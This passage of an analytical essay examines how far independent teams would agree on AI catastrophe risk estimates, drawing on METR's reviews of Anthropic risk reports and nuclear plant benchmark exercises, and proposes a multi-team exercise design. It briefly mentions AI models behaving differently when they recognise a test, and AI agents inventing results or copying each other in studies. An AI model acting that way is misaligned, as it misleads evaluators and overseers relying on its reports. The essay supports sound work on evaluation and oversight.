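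The language model supplied the estimates for the other scenarios, and one human expert reviewed them for implausible values. Estimates from its five personas varied less than those from the human experts. The personas all ran on the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence, much like agreement among ASSURANCE teams that took their failure rates from one source. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them mainly to help experts find the particular factors they disagree on.

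### A developer's judgement and an outside review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low. One concern is that AI could accelerate AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

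In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

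METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. METR also calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, using figures from the private report that an outsider with only the public version would not have had.

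METR also made its own assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR relied on this evidence and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

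The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. The table lists METR's results and two other figures from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Expectation of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
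| METR's index estimate, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's index estimate, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

These figures are much closer together than most plant estimates, but they are rates of progress, which analysts can partly measure, rather than probabilities of a rare accident. They also fall on both sides of the threshold of two. The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty widen the range to 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. An analyst who quoted only the interval would leave out the larger source of uncertainty, as a reactor team does when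 it varies its failure rates but keeps its fault tree fixed.

The estimates may also describe different things. METR thought that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Analysts who accept these figures would then disagree about whether the pace has doubled if some count the whole increase and others count only AI's contribution.

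Readers can check only part of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could publish their main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason when acceleration is the danger under study, though the company also has a commercial interest in secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

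More access might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. A second team with the same access might well have reached a different figure, as teams given the same plant documents often did.

Secrecy has mattered less in other reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Except where the report says otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

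### Inputs, arithmetic, structure and probability

An outsider can check an estimate's inputs, arithmetic, model structure and final probability. The plant exercises give very different grounds for confidence in each.

Outsiders should be able to reproduce inputs that are simple facts. Once the ASSURANCE organisers told everyone the length of the ten-inch pipe, that source of disagreement disappeared. METR (2026) found a comparable problem in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, in which the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Anyone with the survey forms could confirm the mistake. But METR also objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and two competent reviewers could disagree about how much weight to give such a survey, just as two analysts can interpret the same failure reports differently.

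Outsiders who want to check inputs also depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public information on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

Arithmetic is the easiest part to reproduce. Anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six numbers, and a programmer with the SaferAI model and its inputs could rerun the simulation. The DIGMAP teams found their mix-up of units by comparing calculations. But this kind of check requires numbers. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Unless these phrases have agreed numerical meanings, readers can get very different risk estimates from them. A reader who takes them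 to mean 1 per cent and 70 per cent gets a risk of 0.3 per cent, while one who takes them to mean 10 per cent and 50 per cent gets 5 per cent.

Outsiders can reproduce the structure of someone else's model, but they shouldn't expect to arrive at the same structure if they build their own. Even when teams trace their differences to particular modelling choices, as in DIGMAP, they may not be able to show which choice is right.

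Cotra's analysis of the METR results has a structure simple enough to examine in this way. She reasons that AI must speed up researchers' work by much more than it speeds up overall progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, and the rate at which researchers find better methods has risen by a factor s, the speed-up in labour is:

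speed-up in labour = s²

With s between 2 and 3, the result is 4 to 9. If labour had only half the weight of computing power, the exponent would be 3 and the result 8 to 27. A reader can verify both calculations in a minute, but not which exponent describes Anthropic. Cotra raises her own estimate to about 10, because better methods get harder to find as progress speeds up, and notes that staff estimated a twelvefold speed-up in their own work in informal polls. Twelve is close to her figure, but it also lies between 8 and 27, so the polls don't settle which exponent is right. (She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.)

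Whether to treat the steps as independent is another structural choice. Suppose an attack needs five steps and an expert gives each a 50 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time. If attackers who manage the first step are skilled enough to manage each later one 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Murray and colleagues therefore asked their experts to assume, when estimating each step, that the previous one had succeeded, but a checker would need the experts' written reasons to see whether the experts did so.

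The plant exercises give little reason to expect that independent teams will reproduce a final probability, even to within a factor of ten, unless they start from many of the same assumptions. Outside reviewers can check whether a probability follows from its assumptions and how much it changes under different ones, but they should not treat this as confirming that the probability is right.

METR did so in its review of the February report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged that the company's evidence didn't establish this, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Similarly, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low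 but found several of the supporting claims weak, and gave weight to the weeks the model had already spent in public use. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so it can't inform the decision to release a model.

### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

Reactor analysts assess a design that stays largely the same for decades, but AI models change much faster. METR published its review of the August report in November, more than three months after the date of the models it covered, and by then Anthropic had newer ones. A three-year benchmark exercise like ASSURANCE would describe systems that nobody used any more. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its own analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so results for one model may be a poor guide to the next.

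Reactor analysts also have records of component failures, though even these are too sparse for some purposes. No similar record exists of AI catastrophes or of near misses in which safeguards failed. More data exist on cyberattacks, because criminals attack companies all the time. Murray and colleagues could base their starting values on case studies and reports of real attacks. Someone could later compare a forecast of yearly damage with actual losses.

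AI evaluators can run the same model thousands of times, whereas the Halden organisers had only fourteen crews. Thousands of runs are enough to test for failure probabilities as low as 10⁻³ if the runs represent real use. But a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it recognises a test, which Anthropic names as another limitation. If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, extra runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but don't bring the estimate closer to the failure rate in real use.

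Copies of one model also share the same flaws, as do the copies of a program in the DIGMAP protection system. Using a second copy to check the first may therefore add little protection.

Human attackers look for weak targets and change their methods when a defence works, whereas the grid doesn't fail more often because a plant has weak pumps. An analyst therefore can't multiply a fixed rate of attacks by the chance of success, because each may depend on the other. The experts in the SaferAI study disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attacks.

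Finally, reactor analysts agree on what core damage means, whereas AI risk estimates measure different outcomes. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Forecasters in the tournament gave separate estimates for extinction by 2100 and for the death of at least a tenth of humanity. SaferAI's models estimate yearly economic damage. Converting one of these estimates into another requires further assumptions.

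### Rules that depend on an estimated risk

Some regulators set a maximum level of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. They ask whether AI rules should include similar risk thresholds, or capability thresholds, which require safety measures once a model has a specified capability.

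A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, and regulators can apply one scale to cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also commits a company to a limit before the company has found a risk and has more reason to argue that the risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates still highly unreliable.

Critics can conclude from the plant exercises that a legal limit on risk is unenforceable. If the law had banned any technology with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, AI would have been allowed on the median superforecaster's estimate and banned on the median expert's. A company that can choose its assessor could choose one whose estimate falls below the limit. To win in court, a regulator would also have to show that the lower estimate is wrong, and no accident record can show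 that.

Defenders of risk estimates answer that regulators needn't use them that way. Koessler and colleagues recommend that the estimates inform decisions without determining them. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold at the point where the risk would become too high. It would then rely mainly on capability tests. Koessler and colleagues compare this with the NRC's use of safety goals to decide whether all plants need a new requirement. The NRC also doesn't base its decisions about changes at a single plant on calculated risk alone.

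The second position fits the evidence better, but the nuclear comparison makes AI risk assessment look stronger than it is. An NRC engineer who distrusts a risk estimate can rely instead on detailed design rules and decades of operating experience. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. If the other inputs to a decision are also weak, a poor risk estimate can still determine the outcome.

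Replacing risk with something easier to measure doesn't remove the dispute either. Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress. The company said in August that it had not reached the threshold, METR thought it plausible that it had, and Cotra took METR's findings to mean that it had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The words "or expect" in the policy had left that decision largely to the company's judgement. Still, the threshold gave METR a specific claim to contest, which a general assurance of safety would not have done.

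Existing rules require risk assessments more than numerical estimates. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but it sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks would be intolerable, but they could use capabilities instead of estimated risk to define this.

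Outside audits are becoming more common. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors with access like an employee's could check inputs and arithmetic that the public can't see. To check a probability, they would need the company to state one and explain how it got there.

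## How to run a multi-team exercise on AI catastrophe risk

Even an auditor with full access to a company examines only that company's estimate of the risk. To learn how much other competent analysts would have differed, several teams would have to assess the same AI system separately, as teams did for the ammonia store in ASSURANCE. As of December 2026, no such exercise appears to have been published.

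### What organisers have tried and proposed

Government testing institutes have come closest to such an exercise. In a pilot in November 2024, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested the same model and documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method had affected the results. The first finding that NIST, the American standards agency, lists concerns the effect of small methodological differences. The UK AI Security Institute describes a third exercise, on AI agents, with participants from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere. But these exercises compared test results, and teams that agree on a model's test score can still disagree about how many criminals would misuse it.

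Other projects compare probabilities but not risk models. SaferAI's nine experts all put numbers into a structure the modellers had already built, so the study couldn't show how much a different structure would have changed the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard on which four AI models forecast the same catastrophes. In September 2026, the four models' estimates of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent.

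*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) makes the nearest proposal, which is that the US government copy a yearly exercise from its terrorism insurance programme. In that exercise, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. Most insurers have to take part, and at least 90 per cent respond.

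An AI version of the insurers' exercise would produce a lot of useful information about costs, but it would not be a benchmark exercise, because the insurers don't estimate how likely the attack is. Under the instructions quoted in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), each insurer also reports its own losses, so the answers should differ even if all the insurers agree about the attack.

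The plant exercises suggest a design that would come closer to measuring disagreement about risk, although nobody has tried it on an AI system.

### One question with one meaning

Cyberattacks are a good first subject because the teams would have some data. The organisers might ask for the probability that misuse of a particular model contributes to a cyberattack with losses above $10 billion in 2028.

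That wording is still too imprecise. Suppose two teams agree on all the facts. They expect one attack every ten years with direct losses above $10 billion. They think attackers would use the model in 20 per cent of large attacks, and that it would decide whether the attack succeeded in 5 per cent of those. They also agree that indirect losses, such as lost business at other companies, bring the total to five times the direct losses, and that attacks above the loss threshold become five times as common when the threshold is cut to a fifth.

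The first team counts total losses and any use of the model. The second counts only direct losses, and only attacks that would have failed without the model:

First team: 0.1 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per year

Second team: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001 per year

The results differ by a factor of 100, although the teams don't disagree about anything in the world.

The organisers can prevent this by defining each part of the question in the dossier, the set of documents that every team receives.

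| Part of the question | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| Model | One version, which the developer keeps unchanged and available to the teams |
| Deployment | Who can use the model, through which products, and whether anyone can download it |
| Safeguards | The filters and account checks in force on a stated date, which the teams assume will stay the same |
| Contribution | Without this model, the attack would have failed or caused a loss below the threshold |
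| Loss | More than $10 billion in direct costs to the victims, in 2026 dollars |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2028 |
| Alternatives | A list of the other AI models that attackers could use instead |

The last row matters because of how the table defines contribution. If two models are equally useful to criminals, neither counts as contributing to an attack as long as the other is available, even if the attack would have been impossible without AI. The organisers therefore have to say whether teams should compare the model with its rivals, with a world without such models, or with both.

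Published surveys show how much the definition of catastrophe matters. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. But an outcome could count as catastrophic in the MIT study if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, according to *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the study. The Institute's panel answered a question similar to the dashboard's, which requires more than 800 million deaths. The two groups may also disagree about AI, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

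*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is a better example to follow. In it, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reach several stated capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

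### Four rounds

In the first round, each team works from the dossier alone and chooses its own scenarios, method and numbers. In each later round, the organisers fix one more part of the analysis. The spreads in the table are invented to show how the organisers could interpret the results.

| Round | What the organisers have fixed | Standard deviation of estimates (base-10 logarithms) | Error factor |
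|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the dossier | 1.2 | 94 |
| 2 | Also the list of scenarios | 0.9 | 30 |
| 3 | Also the structure of the model | 0.6 | 10 |
| 4 | Also the inputs | 0.1 | 1.5 |

If the causes of disagreement are unrelated, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) can be added. The variance falls from 1.44 to 0.81 in the second round, so the choice of scenarios accounts for 44 per cent of the original disagreement. By the same calculation, the structure accounts for 31 per cent and the inputs for 24 per cent.

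If the estimates move closer together in the second round, the teams had left out different things in the first. Suppose one team considers only attacks on single companies and estimates the risk at 0.1 per cent. Another also considers an attack on a software supplier whose updates spread to thousands of customers, and estimates 2 per cent. When the first team has to include the supplier attack, its estimate rises to 1.1 per cent, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 20 to less than two.

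The list should combine the scenarios from all the first-round reports. In ASSURANCE a single team supplied the list, and its method didn't require the length of a pipe. The organisers can also appoint people who only write scenarios, and Carpenter and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* for keeping them independent of the people who estimate probabilities and losses. Each team should still give a probability for routes that aren't on the list, or the second-round estimates will leave out any routes that everyone has overlooked.

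In the third round, the teams disagree only about numbers. In earlier rounds, one team may assume that each attacker tries once, while another allows further attempts after a failure. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 per cent with a single attempt and 39 per cent with 50 independent attempts. A common structure would include repeated attempts but let each team estimate how many there are.

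By the fourth round, every team should get the same answer. Any remaining difference points to an ambiguous instruction or a mistake, such as the mix-up of units in DIGMAP.

Some of the ASSURANCE teams changed more than the organisers had asked them to, which made the cause of the improvement hard to identify. To avoid this, each team could submit a working computer model with its estimate. The organisers could then replace one assumption at a time in every model and recalculate the results themselves. They could also restore the original assumption before testing the next one, which would reveal differences that cancel each other out.

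### What each team hands in

Every team should give a median and a range that it believes has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The organisers can then check whether the ranges are wide enough to cover the disagreement between teams. Some analysts will object that there is too little evidence to give any probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends additional tools for expressing uncertainty. A team that has this objection could submit upper and lower limits instead of a single best estimate.

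The teams should also list their assumptions and say how much their results would change under the most plausible alternative to each one. The organisers can then compare the lists to find some of the assumptions that a team doesn't know it has made. For example, if fourteen teams state how many attempts an attacker makes and one does not, the organisers can ask that team what number it assumed.

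Each team should send its first-round estimate to an outside custodian, who releases all of them on the same day so that no team can imitate another's. In an experiment reported in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents analyse the same stock market data. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of the results, but the spread collapsed after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. Human teams may be less prone to this, but a respected institute's early estimate could easily influence them.

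Some teams should use the same method, so that the organisers can separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Of fifteen teams, five could use a step-by-step model like SaferAI's, five could estimate the final probability directly, and five could choose freely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a framework for teams that prefer the reactor approach. This design would also address a dispute over what to ask experts. In an online discussion, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if asked about the yearly risk, instead of whether an attacker with a certain AI model could complete a certain step.

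### Quantities that can be checked later

The four rounds can show why teams disagree but not who is right, so the organisers should also ask teams to forecast outcomes that can be observed within months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, an expert panel forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

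The most useful quantities to predict are ones that also appear in the teams' risk models. Teams could predict how long professional testers will need to get past the AI model's safeguards, how many accounts the developer will close for attempted hacking in the next six months, and what share of a new set of hacking tasks the AI model will solve. If a team's prediction of the testers' time is wrong by a factor of ten, the organisers can correct that input in the team's risk model and see how much the final estimate changes.

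These checks can also reveal errors that the teams share. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined American forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases, which researchers could compare with the actual numbers. The combined forecast reduced the error by 34 per cent relative to the benchmark, hardly more than the best single model's 33 per cent. If the models had been unbiased and their errors unrelated, the reduction would have been about 97 per cent. The organisers of an AI exercise could measure the correlation between the teams' errors in the same way and use it to decide how much weight to give the teams' agreement on the final probability.

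The organisers must say in advance who will measure each quantity and how. Attackers rarely announce which AI model they used, so a count of AI-assisted attacks may depend on what investigators happen to find. Even if a team makes good predictions about safeguards and closed accounts, that is only indirect evidence that its estimate for a $10 billion attack is accurate.

### Seven teams or fifteen

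Most plant exercises had too few teams to measure the spread precisely. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a normal distribution, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation between teams runs from

s × √((n − 1) / χ²₀.₉₅) to s × √((n − 1) / χ²₀.₀₅)

where s is the measured standard deviation, n is the number of teams, and the two χ² values are the 95th and 5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For seven teams these are 12.59 and 1.64, so the true value lies between 0.69 and 1.92 times the measured one. Fifteen teams narrow this to between 0.77 and 1.46 times, and thirty to between 0.83 and 1.28.

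The intervals look wider when converted into error factors. If the measured standard deviation is 1, the error factor is about 44. The interval for the true error factor runs from about 14 to 1,400 with seven teams, and from about 18 to 250 with fifteen. Going from seven to fifteen teams therefore rules out the most extreme values, but doubling the number again would help much less and be difficult to staff.

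Dividing fifteen teams into three groups of five loses little precision if results vary equally within each group. The organisers can then pool the groups and estimate that the true spread among teams using the same approach is between 0.76 and 1.52 times the measured value. But they could hardly tell whether one approach produces more consistent results than another, because with five teams in each group, one standard deviation has to be about 2.5 times the other before the difference is statistically significant (at the 5 per cent level, in a one-sided test).

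All these figures assume that the teams are a random sample of competent analysts working independently. If the teams all come from the same few organisations, the true spread could lie well outside the interval.

### Practical objections

A developer may refuse to share its evidence, or share it only on condition that nobody publishes it, as Anthropic did with much of what METR saw. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, because assessors need deep access, but such access creates risks of misuse and of exposing trade secrets. An exercise can at least measure how much the confidential evidence changes the estimates. All fifteen teams would receive a public dossier, and after the first round, a few would also see the confidential evidence and estimate again. If their estimates hardly change, the public can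 rely on analyses of the public dossier almost as much as on those that use the confidential evidence. If they change by a factor of ten, the developer will find it harder to argue that outsiders have enough information.

A detailed scenario of an attack on a software supplier could help criminals, but the organisers can publish the probabilities for each step without naming the weaknesses that make it possible. For biological weapons, even a list of steps may be too dangerous to publish, which is another reason to start with cyberattacks. The biorisk study avoided this problem because its questions were about the size of the epidemic and the AI's test results, and an exercise on biological weapons might have to be limited to such questions.

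Cost is a weaker objection. Gao and Xiao estimate that 164 human teams in an earlier finance study spent 27 person-years on the work, or about two person-months per team. An AI risk model would take longer. Murray and colleagues report that experts took weeks or months to complete two rounds of estimates for a single scenario. If each of fifteen teams needed six person-months, the total would be 7.5 person-years, or $3 million at $400,000 per person-year. That is less than the $4 million to $7 million the American terrorism insurance programme costs each year, and less than the $7 million cost of the joint model of earthquake sources.

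A newer model will probably be out before the exercise ends, even if the exercise is much shorter than ASSURANCE, which took three years. Three people per team could do six person-months of work in two months, so the whole exercise might take four or five months. The organisers can keep the results useful for longer by also asking what the risk would be if a model scored higher on a stated test, as the biorisk study did. Findings about why teams disagree should stay useful even longer. For example, if teams differ mainly because they make different assumptions about repeated attempts, that will probably also be true for the next model.

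A harder problem is that the teams may think alike. Ziosi and colleagues note that the ability to evaluate advanced AI rigorously is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. Even people who work separately can make the same mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected by chance. The organisers should therefore also recruit insurers, reactor analysts, police investigators and people who doubt that AI poses much risk. The developer's own analysts could form one team, as the builder of the Grohnde reactor did at Ispra. But a reactor analyst who knows little about hacking may add errors as well as independence.

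Finally, the teams may feel pressure to agree, especially if a government hopes to use the result. An AI exercise should therefore aim only to measure disagreement, and not seek consensus as the Ispra exercises did. The organisers should promise in advance to publish every first-round estimate unchanged, whatever the teams conclude after discussion. They could identify teams only by number, as in ASSURANCE, so that a team with an outlying estimate doesn't risk its reputation. Readers then couldn't check whether a low estimate came from a team with a financial interest, so the report should still give each team's type of employer and sources of funding.

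### Who could host it

The network of government institutes is the strongest candidate. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government says Britain coordinates it. Its members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). They already have experience testing one model together and comparing their methods. But a government institute may hesitate to publish an estimate that contradicts its country's policy, and the joint tests gave its staff no practice estimating the frequency of rare disasters.

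The Nuclear Energy Agency, by contrast, has run several benchmark exercises but has no special knowledge of AI. It could lend organisers to the network or review the design. The Forecasting Research Institute knows how to run large panels and score forecasts, but the organisers of a benchmark exercise would also have to examine how each team built its model.

Whoever hosts the exercise, the developer shouldn't choose or pay the teams. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which developers chose and paid supposedly external assessors, set the scope, and could sometimes veto negative results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, a list of assessors managed by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings. A voluntary exercise can adopt the first two, and a contract could partly replace the legal right to publish.

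The host would also need to control what the teams test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that small differences in implementation, model version, or even request timing can produce substantially different results. The simplest solution is to run the main tests once, put the results in the dossier, and log any extra tests that teams request.

### AI systems as extra teams

AI analysts would make a large exercise much cheaper. Gao and Xiao ran 150 AI agents through all three stages of their experiment in about 25 hours for $1,558. AI forecasts are also becoming more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched its superforecasters on a standard set of questions.

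AI systems agree too much to be treated as independent teams. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 0 and 70 per cent. An organiser who treated the models as 241 teams would conclude that the risk is known to within a factor of five. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, because they plausibly reflect what people have written, including published surveys of experts.

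Studies of other tasks show how much such overlap matters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how sentences relate to each other, and found that they provided about as much information as two independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. By the formula for correlated teams, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Choosing the best models may not reduce the overlap, since *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest off-the-shelf models made closely correlated predictions.

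Organisers could get more varied answers by giving AI agents different instructions, but the instructions may then determine the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three data sets. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when they told the agents to look for supporting evidence than when they told them the hypothesis was implausible. A third of the runs failed a validity check, and some agents in pilot runs invented their results.

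One or two AI teams from different developers could still take part if the organisers report their estimates separately and leave them out of the measured spread. The organisers would also need to isolate the agents from each other, because in Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that weren't isolated found and copied each other's work.

AI analysts could be more useful before the human teams start. Bertran and colleagues point out that running many of them on a written specification can reveal how much disagreement comes from choices the specification leaves open. The organisers could give a hundred AI analysts a draft of the question and read the assumptions behind the highest and lowest answers. If half the analysts count indirect losses and half don't, the organisers can clarify which losses to count before fifteen teams spend two months answering different questions.
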